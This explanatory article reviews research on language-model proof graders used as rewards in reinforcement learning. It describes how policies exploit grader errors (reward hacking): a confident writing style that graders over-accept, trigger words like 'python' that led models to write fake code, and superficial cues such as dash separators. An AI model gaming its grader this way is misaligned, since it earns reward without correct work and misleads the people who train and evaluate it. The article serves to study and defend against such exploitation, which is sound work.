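# Making language-model proof graders resistant to exploitation in reinforcement learning

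## How a proof grader supplies the reward, and why training finds its errors

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like those with high rewards become more likely. Developers of large language models use it heavily for mathematics, usually with a small program that extracts the final answer from the model's response and scores it by comparing it with an answer key. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

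Proofs can't be rewarded by checking a final answer, because a problem such as "Show that there are infinitely many primes" has none to look up. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a model that the company DeepSeek built to write proofs in ordinary language. They add that even when a problem does end in a number, a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. They observed that models rewarded for final answers still often wrote invalid proofs, and often declared flawed proofs valid.

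Training produces far too many proofs for human experts to mark. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems and had mathematicians score only a random sample of the proofs that a model wrote for them. They note that marking by hand gets slower as problems get harder and mistakes subtler. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of 4 billion parameters on olympiad proofs, using batches of 64 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 1,024 proofs per batch. A thousand such batches would need about a million marks.

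So another language model grades the proofs. The model in training is the *policy*. The *grader* is the language model that turns a proof into a reward, together with its prompt and any tools. Papers also call it a judge or a verifier. Qu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as their grader. In their preliminary tests, it did nearly as well as the larger GPT-OSS-120B and graded faster, which matters because a slow grader delays the whole training run.

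Using a proof grader's score as the reward can work. Shao and colleagues trained a grader that gives 0, 0.5 or 1, then used its score to train a model that solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to human experts, with a great deal of search at answering time. But the policy can also raise its reward through the grader's mistakes instead of through better proofs, which is called *exploitation*, or reward hacking.

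### One training step

Both projects used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem, the policy writes a group of proofs, and the grader gives each one a reward. To compute a proof's *advantage*, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from the proof's reward and, in the original version, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes proofs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Every token of a proof gets the same advantage, so if a proof passes despite a false lemma, the update reinforces the lemma as strongly as the valid steps around it.

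Suppose the policy writes four proofs of a hard problem and all four are flawed. A perfect grader gives each proof a 0, so every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from this problem.

If the grader wrongly accepts the fourth proof, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1 and their mean is 0.25. The accepted proof has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each of the others has −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43, gives advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58. The mistake turns a step that would have had no effect into one that strongly reinforces a flawed proof. The advantages would be the same if the fourth proof had been the only correct one.

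*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias because it weights questions differently depending on their difficulty. It proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops both this division and a normalization for length, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. If the grader wrongly accepts one proof in a group of G and rejects the rest, the accepted proof's advantage with the division is √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for a group of four and 3.87 for a group of sixteen. Without the division, it stays below 1. The division therefore reinforces accepted proofs most strongly on the problems where acceptances are rarest, which are also the problems where an acceptance is most likely to be a mistake.

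### Error rates, and why precision can be so low

Papers on graders use the vocabulary of medical tests, with "positive" meaning that the grader accepts the proof.

| Quantity | What it measures | Name in papers |
|---|---|---|
| t | share of correct proofs that the grader accepts | true positive rate, recall |
| 1 − t | share of correct proofs that the grader rejects (*false rejection*) | false negative rate |
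| f | share of flawed proofs that the grader accepts (*false acceptance*) | false positive rate |
| 1 − f | share of flawed proofs that the grader rejects | true negative rate |
| Precision | share of accepted proofs that are in fact correct | precision |

When proofs are marked out of 7, the same terms describe giving too many or too few marks, but calculating a single rate requires a cut-off for which marks count as correct. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, counts 6 or 7 as correct.

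Unlike the other rows, precision depends on how good the policy is. Suppose 2% of the policy's proofs are correct, and the grader accepts 95% of correct proofs (t) and 10% of flawed ones (f). Out of 1,000 proofs, the grader accepts 19 of the 20 correct ones and 98 of the 980 flawed ones. Only 19 of its 117 acceptances are correct, so its precision is about 16%. Its overall accuracy is 90%, lower than the 98% it would get by rejecting every proof. Raising precision to 50% at the same t would require reducing f from 10% to about 2%.

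Real graders can fall in this region. Mahdavi and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 2025 model, on a fixed set of 204 proofs from 2025 competitions, few of them correct. With a general-purpose prompt and a majority vote over five judgements, the model accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct.

### Constant error rates mostly slow learning

A precision of 16% looks fatal, since five of every six rewarded proofs are flawed. For training it need not be.

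Let P(correct) be the probability that the policy's proof is correct. A correct proof earns the reward of 1 with probability t, and a flawed proof earns it with probability f. So

expected reward = t × P(correct) + f × (1 − P(correct)) = f + (t − f) × P(correct).

If t and f are fixed and t is larger than f, the policy can raise its expected reward only by raising P(correct). The f at the front is the same for every proof, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group mean. This leaves the true signal multiplied by t − f, which is 0.85 in the example. Flawed proofs receive most of the rewards there only because there are so many of them. A correct approach receives 0.95 on average, compared with 0.10 for any particular flawed approach, so over many groups training favors the correct approach.

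Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked this out for GRPO. They write J for t − f (statisticians know it as Youden's index) and p for the probability of a bad response, and in an idealized model they derive

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where the t in dp/dt is time, η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of J settles the direction. Bad responses die out when J is positive, drift when it is zero, and take over when it is negative. To test this they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and corrupted the rewards artificially. Accuracy rose or fell on the predicted side of J = 0. The tasks were programs, not proofs.

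The claim that random errors only slow training holds in the limit of unlimited training, but real runs are finite. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists end scores from the same Python experiments: 20.8 with clean rewards, compared with 16.0 at J = 0.3 when false rejections dominated and 14.6 at the same J when false acceptances did. The survey also cites a run in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards flipped, although J = 0.4 should have meant only slower training. So random errors do hurt final performance, and false acceptances seem to hurt it more than false rejections do.

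This analysis assumes that, for a given question, the chance of a wrong reward depends only on whether the response is correct, and that the two error rates add up to less than one (the same condition as t > f). *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, start from a similar model and derive corrections that cancel the noise on average. The assumption fails if the grader's errors also depend on how the proof looks.

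### When the error rate depends on how the proof is written

Let f vary with the style of the proof. Suppose the policy can write in a plain style, in which 10% of its proofs are correct and the grader accepts 5% of the flawed ones, or in a confident style full of phrases like "a standard argument shows", in which 2% are correct and the grader accepts 60% of the flawed ones. Let t be 95% in both. The expected reward is then

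- plain: 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.14
- confident: 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.02 ≈ 0.61

(The figures are invented.) The policy more than quadruples its reward by changing style, while the share of correct proofs falls to a fifth. The constant-rate formula still holds within each style, but it fails across styles because f is no longer the same for every proof in the group, so subtracting the mean no longer removes it. In a mixed group, the flawed confident proofs tend to score above the mean, so GRPO reinforces them.

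An audit before training could easily miss this. If only 1% of the policy's early proofs use the confident style, the average false-acceptance rate is about 5.6%. By the end of training it is 60%, even though the grader hasn't changed. The same can happen with types of argument. A grader that catches circular reasoning but tends to miss invented lemmas would steer the policy towards invented lemmas.

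In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran the controlled version of this experiment, though on sums of decimal numbers rather than proofs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B against an exact checker that they had deliberately altered to also accept any response containing a chosen word. Accuracy stalled when the word was "Certainly" and collapsed when it was "python". Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6% respectively, compared with 85.6% for a clean checker.

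A model that opens with "Certainly" still does the sum properly, whereas the models that drifted towards "python" wrote imitation code, ran nothing, and gave an arbitrary number. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have under a perfect checker. Triggers that are common at the start of training and have a negative conditional advantage lead to collapse. Common triggers with a positive conditional advantage lead to a plateau, since nearly every response soon earns full reward and nothing is left to learn from. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tend to fade out before they do harm.

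The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training turned out. In another variant, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the true one, above or below. When Egashira and colleagues limited this tolerance to one side of the true answer, the initial false-acceptance rate fell, but the result of training got worse.

Systematic false rejections did less damage than false acceptances. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then continued to improve. A policy can learn to avoid false rejections but must still solve the problem to earn the reward, whereas a false acceptance rewards it without a correct solution.

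All these flaws were planted, but Gupta and Joshi describe training runs in which policies found natural ones. In one run, nearly all the outputs came to start with the same stock phrase. There are signs that proof graders' errors depend on style in the same way, though this is less well established. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a trivial rule for a public test set of proofs that humans had marked. It called a proof right only if the problem didn't mention a triangle and the text contained a row of three dashes. The rule scored 65%, ahead of GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8B as graders. The dashes worked because OpenAI's reasoning models used them as dividers and also wrote more correct proofs than the other models did. A grader trained on such data can learn to rely on the dashes as well as the mathematics.

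They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as a grader on proofs from the same source. Its precision rose from 23% to 54% on the 204 competition proofs. On problems with numerical answers, where they had balanced the set so that neither style nor source indicated whether a proof was correct, precision went from 60% to 63%, a change within the noise. They suspect that the grader had mainly learned to spot poor proof-writing, such as missing justifications. If so, it would give too much reward to flawed proofs that are well written.

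### GPT-5 and 48 flawed proofs

A stronger grader can still accept flawed proofs. To reduce manual grading, Mahdavi and colleagues gave GPT-5, in its high-thinking mode, 48 proofs by GPT-OSS of problems 5 and 6 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, 24 for each problem. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them.

GPT-5 had a false-acceptance rate of 14.6% and an accuracy of 85.4% (the paper's figure of 87.2% is an error). Its precision was zero because none of the proofs were correct. GPT-5 was much stronger than the model that wrote the proofs, so using a grader stronger than the policy does not guarantee that it will reject incorrect proofs.

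Mahdavi and colleagues tried putting a reference solution in the prompt and taking a majority vote over five judgements, but report that neither solved the problem. If each GPT-5 judgement had independently had a 14.6% chance of accepting a flawed proof, a majority of five would have passed about one of the 48 flawed proofs. The problem persisted, which suggests that GPT-5 repeatedly accepted the same flawed proofs. Repeated errors of this kind are the ones a policy can learn to exploit. However, this was one small test of a 2025 model on two very hard problems, and it involved no training.

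### Grading, selecting and training

How much harm a given error rate does depends on how hard something is pushing against the grader.

Grading a fixed set of proofs puts the least optimization pressure on the grader, because the proofs were not selected for their effect on it. Here f is an average over the set. Most published error rates, including those of Mahdavi and colleagues, come from fixed sets.

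Picking the best of n proofs puts more pressure on the grader because it searches the policy's output for the highest score, though it leaves the policy unchanged. On a problem that the policy cannot solve, if f is 10% and errors are independent from proof to proof, the chance that at least one flawed proof passes is 57% for 8 proofs and 97% for 32. Selection is useful when the policy sometimes succeeds. On problem 2 of the same olympiad, which is at the edge of GPT-OSS-120B's ability, Mahdavi and colleagues generated 256 proofs, cut them to 16 by a knockout tournament and judged each survivor 32 times. The winner was correct half the time, whereas their simpler baseline never produced a correct proof. As the search gets more intensive, the result depends more on the very few flawed proofs that the grader rates highest, and Gupta and Joshi point to theory showing that measurements at low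 compute cannot predict the outcome of such a search.

Training applies the most optimization pressure to the grader because it changes what the policy writes. When the grader accepts a flawed proof during training, the reward makes the policy more likely to write similar proofs for later problems. Best-of-n sampling can also find such a proof by chance, but it leaves the policy unchanged, so similar proofs are no more likely on the next problem.

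Results at one level can therefore mislead about another. Egashira and colleagues cite a comparison, on problems with final answers, in which language-model graders beat rule-based checkers on a fixed dataset but then produced worse policies, because the policies learned to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report that the true negative rate of a grader without reference answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 across generators of increasing strength, so the share of flawed responses it accepted rose from 32% to 83%. These were separate generators, not one policy in training, and Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has yet directly measured how far fixed-set audits understate the problem during reinforcement learning. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that reward can rise while correctness falls, and that this cannot in general be detected from the training record alone.

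## Deciding whether the grader sees a reference solution

Besides the problem and the proof, a grader's prompt may include a *reference solution*, a *marking scheme*, both, or neither. A reference solution is a known correct proof for comparison. A marking scheme lists what earns or loses marks on that particular problem, usually out of 7. These options overlap because a model usually writes the scheme from the reference. Some defences against empty answers leave out even the problem.

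Published tests have given conflicting results on whether a reference solution helps the grader. They measure how well graders judge fixed sets of proofs or pick the best of several. None of the main studies compares a policy trained with a reference in the grader's prompt to one trained without it.

### What a reference can expose, and how it can mislead

Without a reference solution, the grader has to work out what a solution requires. If it can't solve the problem, it may fail to detect that a proof covers only the easy part.

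Problem 2 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for all large n. The only such pair is a = b = 1. A grader that sees the reference solution can reject a proof that ends with any other pair, even if it can't find the mistake. But the reference's answer doesn't help the grader catch a proof that reaches a = b = 1 by a bad argument. Many proof problems also have no final answer to compare.

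A reference solution can also cause false rejections, in which the grader marks down a valid proof because it differs from the reference. Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) includes a reference solution that depends on one lemma and proves it twice, by Rolle's theorem and by Descartes' rule of signs. A grader that had seen only the Rolle version might take marks off a valid proof that used Descartes' rule.

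The same solution shows how a false acceptance could arise. At one point it derives b = c = 0 from r₁b + c = 0 and r₂b + c = 0, using the fact that r₁ and r₂ differ. A submission could copy every line without ever establishing that fact. It would look almost identical to the reference, so a grader that looks for resemblance would pass it. The marking scheme for this problem deducts a point for that omission.

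Ma and colleagues found errors of this kind when they inspected 50 proofs on which their best grader's marks differed from the experts'. The grader gave too high a mark to some proofs that were laid out like the marking scheme but had false central claims.

### Comparing the four inputs

For their main test, Ma and colleagues collected 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had written for 145 competition problems from 2022 to 2025. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7. Six models then graded the same proofs with each of the four inputs. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance between the grader's mark and the experts' mark. The number in brackets is the average signed error, which is positive when the grader is too generous.

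| Grader | Neither | Reference | Scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
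| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

Every grader did worst with neither document and gained more from the scheme than from the reference. Only o3 did better with both than with the scheme alone. The 95% confidence intervals for "scheme" and "both" overlap for all six graders, so it is uncertain which of the two is better for any single model.

The bracketed numbers follow a more regular pattern. Adding a reference lowered the grader's marks when it had no scheme, but raised them by between 0.31 and 0.82 points for all six models when it already had one. The increase helped o3, which had been too harsh with the scheme alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o were already too generous, so the reference made their marks less accurate. Ma and colleagues don't explain the rise. One possibility is that a proof looks better next to a correct solution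 with similar steps.

ProofGrader, the final version of the grader, gives o3 both the reference solution and the marking scheme, and takes the median score of five runs. Its mean absolute error is 0.926, compared with an average of 0.981 for a single run. Taking the median therefore reduces the error by about 0.05, whereas the reference and scheme together reduce it by about 0.7.

Ma and colleagues compared o3's marks with both documents and with neither to see where the documents helped. On weak proofs, which the experts had given 0 to 2, o3 without the documents was too generous by 1.7 points on average. On strong proofs, worth 5 to 7, o3 gave 0.8 points more with the documents than without. The documents therefore widened the gap in marks between strong and weak proofs, and a policy learns from that gap.

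Part of the scheme's advantage over the reference may come from telling the grader how these particular experts divided the marks, since the experts had used the same schemes when they marked the proofs. o3's agreement with the experts got worse when Ma and colleagues gave it the reference and a newly generated scheme, even if the same model had written the new scheme.

### Flawed proofs that look like the reference

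Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, used a harder kind of proof. They inserted errors by hand into the reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, producing 48 flawed solutions with expert marks. Much of each solution still resembles the reference, so a grader that only checks for resemblance should do badly.

The study covers 20 models, 14 of which are in its main comparison of inputs. The grader had the reference solution and the marking scheme in the "full" setting, and neither in the "blind" setting. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with the experts by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and penalizes large disagreements most. When the most common of 16 marks was taken as the grade, agreement was 0.06 higher on average in the full setting than in the blind one. No model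 exceeded 0.53 in the blind setting or reached 0.70 in the full one. The two human annotators' agreement with each other was 0.76.

Some small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, graded better without seeing the reference solution. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often could not follow the reference and made things up in their assessments.

Two base models, with their reasoning mode off, also graded flawed proofs that Claude Opus 4.6 had generated in the same way. Qwen3.5-9B over-marked these proofs by 0.63 points when blind and by 3.23 points with the reference and scheme, so the extra documents made this small grader much more likely to accept a flawed proof. The larger Qwen3.5-27B under-marked them by 3.40 points when blind and over-marked them by 1.54 with the documents, although its agreement with the assigned marks rose from −0.11 to 0.36.

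Fine-tuning the 9B model on such proofs, with a mix of both settings, raised its agreement in the full setting from 0.02 to 0.35 and cut its over-marking to 0.27 points. Its agreement in the blind setting barely changed. A small model can apparently learn to use a reference, though the training data came from only four competitions. Because the full setting always included both the reference and the scheme, the study can't separate their effects.

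### Tests that found little or no benefit

QED-Nano tested the effect of a reference solution separately from that of a marking scheme. Qu and colleagues sampled 60 problems from their training data, generated solutions with two Qwen3 models, and compared candidate graders with and without a reference solution. Every grader had the marking scheme. The error measure depends only on how far each mark lies from the average mark for its problem, so it doesn't change if a grader is too generous by the same amount on every solution.

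| Grader | Scheme | Scheme and reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 1.16 | 1.24 |

The reference made all three slightly worse, so Qu and colleagues left it out of the grader they used for training. The differences are small and have no error bars. They also compared the grades with those of another model, Gemini 3 Pro, whose marks they had found consistent with human judgement. If the reference helped a grader catch a flaw that Gemini had missed, the test would have counted this as an error.

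Mahdavi and colleagues had graders judge each proof correct or incorrect instead of giving it a mark. They used two fixed sets, the 204 proofs from 2025 competitions and 429 of the proofs from Ma and colleagues' dataset. Adding a marking scheme to GPT-OSS-120B's prompt lowered its precision from 46% to 44% on the 204 proofs and raised it from 74% to 80% on the 429.

The scheme did shorten GPT-OSS-120B's average output, from about 16,800 tokens to 10,500 on the first set and from 12,700 to 6,700 on the second. This reduction could matter in training even if accuracy stays the same.

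The Qwen3-30B-A3B grader was trained both with and without a scheme in its prompt. Each cell gives the grader's precision, then the share of correct proofs it accepted.

| Qwen3-30B-A3B as grader | 204 competition proofs | 429 proofs from Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no scheme | 23%, 100% | 39%, 91% |
| Untrained, scheme at test | 24%, 100% | 61%, 85% |
| Trained and tested without a scheme | 54%, 95% | 74%, 66% |
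| Trained and tested with a scheme | 40%, 99% | 77%, 76% |
| Trained without, scheme at test | 60%, 95% | 87%, 59% |

The grader that trained without a scheme but received one at test time had the highest precision on both sets. Mahdavi and colleagues call it their best-performing model and describe the result as surprising. Training without a scheme may force a grader to learn to check the argument instead of matching proofs against the scheme. This is a guess, and the cause could instead be the quality of the training schemes, which GPT-OSS-120B wrote. Training with reference proofs instead of schemes gave nearly the same results.

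It is less clear whether that grader would be the best source of rewards. The paper's accuracy figures imply that about 22% of the 429 proofs were correct. On that basis, the grader accepted roughly 59% of the correct proofs and 2.5% of the flawed ones, a difference of 57 percentage points. The grader that had a scheme throughout accepted 76% and 6%, a difference of 70 points. If error rates stayed constant, a policy would learn faster from the second grader, but the first leaves less to exploit because it accepts fewer flawed proofs.

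### Why the results differ

The strength of the grader explains part of the disagreement. A reference gives the grader more text to follow, and it helps only if the grader can tell harmless differences from fatal ones. Of Ma and colleagues' six graders, only o3 gained from a reference on top of a scheme, and the models that did better without a reference in Ospanov and colleagues' test were small. Strength can't explain all of the disagreement, since GPT-5 gained nothing from the reference once it had a scheme. Strong models may also have seen the official solutions to older problems in training, in which case a reference adds little new information.

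The references also differed in quality. Ma and colleagues used official solutions wherever they could, while Qu and colleagues took many of theirs from an internet forum.

To give a mark out of 7, the grader must judge how much progress an incomplete proof makes, and Ma and colleagues suspect that graders without a reference struggle most with this. A correct-or-incorrect verdict depends only on whether the proof is complete, so a reference has less to improve. But the marking scheme clearly improved correct-or-incorrect verdicts on Ma and colleagues' proofs and not on the 204 others, so the type of mark can't be the only reason the results differ. On Ma and colleagues' proofs, the grader used the same marking scheme as the experts.

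The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about the same proofs. Mean absolute error penalizes uniform generosity, which makes no difference to GRPO. Ma and colleagues also measured how well each grader ranked the three proofs of the same problem. By that measure, adding a reference solution to the scheme helped three graders (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o) and hurt the other three. GPT-4o ranked proofs better with the reference even though its marks moved further from the experts'.

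In a test of best-of-n selection, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and used o3-based graders to pick the best. The grader with both a reference solution and a marking scheme picked better proofs than the one with only a reference solution, which beat the one with neither. Mahdavi and colleagues used the same proofs with GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B as graders and found no gain from a reference solution or marking scheme. Qwen3-235B picked worse proofs when it had both.

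The two studies used different graders and also scored the selected proofs differently. Ma and colleagues averaged the human marks of the selected proofs, whereas Mahdavi and colleagues mainly counted how often the selected proof was correct. Only 14 of the 29 problems had any correct proof among the 16. On the other 15, a grader could raise the average mark by choosing a less flawed proof, but it couldn't raise the accuracy. A different result on a single problem also changes the accuracy by more than 3 percentage points.

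### Defective references

A wrong reference solution is worse than none. If it contains a false claim, the grader may fail correct proofs that contradict the claim and pass flawed ones that repeat it. Flawed proofs for that problem then get higher rewards than correct ones, so training reinforces the error.

Qu and colleagues therefore filtered their data before training. They started from two public collections, one from the Art of Problem Solving forums and one of official competition solutions. They removed problems with images, problems whose statement contained the answer, and problems whose solutions were very short or purely computational. Then they had GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, read each remaining problem with its selected solution and the other forum posts about it, and discarded any that it flagged for one of four defects:

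- The problem or the solution was incomplete.
- The solution treated a major part of the proof as trivial.
- The solution indicated that the problem statement was ambiguous or wrong.
- Another user had pointed out a mistake in the solution or disagreed with it.

The last check uses human readers' comments on the proof, which a proof grader normally doesn't have. The check for gaps is a proof-grading task, so GPT-5-Nano can miss flaws there just as a grader can. Qu and colleagues also asked the model to rate difficulty and identify purely computational problems, but found those labels too noisy to use. About 5,000 problems remained.

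For the training run they also dropped problems on which the starting model never succeeded or already succeeded at least 70% of the time. This was for efficiency, but it probably removed some defective problems too. If a faulty scheme fails every proof, the success rate is zero and the filter removes the problem, but a problem whose scheme wrongly passes a third of flawed proofs would stay in the set.

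This work is still needed when the grader's prompt omits the reference. Gemini 3 Pro wrote QED-Nano's grading schemes using Ma and colleagues' method, which shows the model the reference solutions, so an error in a reference can reach the grader through the scheme.

### Choosing an input

A grader with neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme can mark any problem, including new ones with no known solution, and can't be misled by a faulty reference. But all six models in Ma and colleagues' test were most generous in this condition, by 0.9 to 2.6 points out of 7, and generous errors are more dangerous than harsh ones when the grade is used as a reward. Ospanov and colleagues point out that writing a good scheme without a reference is still an open problem, so grading without either document may be the only option for research questions.

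Giving the grader only a reference solution is reasonable when a trustworthy solution exists but nobody can check a grading scheme for every problem. This reduced the error of all six graders, though for DeepSeek-R1 only from 2.84 to 2.74.

For a small or mid-sized grader, the scheme alone has the best support. It beat the reference for every model that Ma and colleagues tried, shortened GPT-OSS-120B's output, and was used as the grader's input in QED-Nano's training run. Adding the reference makes most sense when the grader is as capable as o3, official solutions are available, and the scheme alone makes the grader too harsh. Since the reference tended to raise marks, a developer considering it should first check how many more of the policy's own flawed proofs the grader accepts with it than without it.

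## Writing marking schemes and paying partial credit

Ma and colleagues based their marking schemes on advice from Evan Chen, whose schemes for the United States Emergent Mathematicians Olympiad (USEMO) are public. Each scheme has three parts:

- *Checkpoints* award marks for definite steps towards a proof.
- *Zero-credit items* are things that look like progress but earn nothing, such as a restatement of the problem or a conjecture with no proof.
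- *Deductions* take one or two marks off for a typical mistake, or cap the total at, say, 5.

Ma and colleagues told the language model that wrote the schemes to reserve at least 4 marks for the main idea and at most 3 for routine work. When a problem has several known solutions, each gets its own chain of checkpoints, and a proof gets the score from its best chain instead of a sum across chains. Only the largest applicable deduction counts, and slips in notation or arithmetic lose no marks unless they break the argument.

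The single-deduction rule limits repeated penalties for the same flaw but doesn't eliminate them. When Ma and colleagues inspected their finished grader's mistakes, they found proofs that missed several checkpoints because of one error and then lost further marks for that same error. Some partly correct proofs scored 0 as a result.

### One scheme worked through

Qu and colleagues published three of the marking schemes behind QED-Nano. One is for a problem that asks for a proof that the sequence defined by a₁ = 1 and aₙ₊₁ = d(aₙ) + c eventually becomes periodic, where d(m) is the number of divisors of m and c is a fixed natural number.

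The proof is short. No divisor of m except m itself exceeds m/2, so d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1. If aₙ is at most 2c + 2, then aₙ₊₁ ≤ (c + 1) + 1 + c = 2c + 2, so no term exceeds 2c + 2. By the pigeonhole principle, an infinite sequence with finitely many possible values must repeat a value. Each term determines the next, so the sequence cycles from then on.

The scheme gives 1 mark for the inequality, 4 for showing that the sequence is bounded and 2 for periodicity:

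| Marks | What earns them |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stating or proving d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1, or a stronger bound |
| 2 | Combining the bound with the rule for the sequence, to get something like aₙ₊₁ ≤ aₙ/2 + C |
| 2 | Concluding that the sequence is bounded |
| 1 | Using the pigeonhole principle to show that a value repeats |
| 1 | Concluding that the sequence is periodic, because each term determines the next |

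Suppose a proof shows that the sequence is bounded and then says only that each term determines the next. It earns 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 points from the checkpoints, but the scheme caps its score at 5 because it never explains why a value must repeat.

Now suppose a submission states the inequality, asserts without proof that the sequence is bounded, and gives the rest of the argument correctly. Under the checkpoints alone, it could get 1 + 2 = 3 marks, although the main part of the proof is missing. A zero-credit item prevents this by giving no marks for deducing periodicity from boundedness unless the proof has established boundedness. The submission therefore gets 1 mark.

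A third proof might rely on d(n) ≤ √n for every n. This is false (2 has two divisors), but the argument needs a bound only for large n, so the mistake is easy to repair and loses the proof one mark. The proof gets 6, which counts as correct under the cut-off that Mahdavi and colleagues used in the NVIDIA study. A reward based on that cut-off would be the same for this proof as for a flawless one.

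### Schemes written by people and by models

Few competitions publish their schemes. One of Chen's, which Ma and colleagues tried as an example in their prompt, differs considerably from the scheme above. The problem is to decide whether only finitely many integers contain the digits 2, 0, 2, 3 in a row in every base from 4 to 10,000. A complete solution earns 7 marks, less 1 or 2 if it has a repairable error. An incomplete solution earns at most 2, because partial marks can't be added together, so no solution can score 3 or 4. The bare answer, a mention of induction and a proof of small cases each earn 0.

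The QED-Nano scheme adds up the marks for each checkpoint, so a policy can raise its reward one mark at a time. Chen's scheme has no intermediate reward between a failed attempt and a nearly complete proof, so a policy that is failing must produce a nearly complete proof before its reward rises.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced the IMO-ProofBench benchmark, whose automatic grader has an even wider gap. It uses only four marks: 7 for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for partial progress and 0 for everything else.

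Marking schemes are easy to generate, and on the whole experts rated them well. Ma and colleagues had two experts score generated schemes from 0 (completely wrong) to 3 (as good as an expert's). The experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's schemes to o3's, and slightly preferred schemes written without a human example in the prompt. Of 36 schemes in the second round, 35 got a 2 or a 3 from both experts. In the final dataset of 145 problems, the experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and high-quality. If a training set of 5,000 problems had the same share of weaker schemes, about 750 problems would have unreliable rewards.

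The generated schemes for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad can be compared directly with those of MathArena, a site where human judges mark models' solutions to new competitions. Problem 6 involves covering a 2025 × 2025 grid with rectangular tiles so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. The generated scheme gives 1 mark for noticing that the uncovered squares form a permutation, which was the only thing QED-Nano got right on the problem. MathArena's scheme gives no marks for this, and Qu and colleagues' human evaluator called it far too trivial to deserve one. On problem 1, QED-Nano reached a wrong answer and received credit under the generated scheme but none under MathArena's.

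Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, tested several ways to generate a scheme. (Hamed Mahdavi led this study, and Sadegh Mahdavi led the one from NVIDIA.) Their grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first sorts known solutions of a problem by approach and finds the group closest to the submitted proof. It then breaks a solution from that group into its main steps, divides 7 marks among the steps and grades the proof against them. The scheme follows the submission's method if someone has already published a solution that uses it.

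They compared three ways of dividing the marks. The plain version shares them among the steps. Another gives more marks to steps that are harder to think of. The third gives marks for intermediate results, so a proof earns credit for establishing an equivalent statement by any route. The table shows the average distance from the human marks on two fixed sets of solutions: those by various models to the 2025 international and US olympiads, and 90 by Gemini 2.5 Pro to shortlisted olympiad problems.

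| How Gemini 2.5 Pro graded | 2025 olympiads | Shortlisted problems |
|---|---|---|
| No reference, no scheme | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Matching reference, no scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Scheme, plain | 1.49 | 1.26 |
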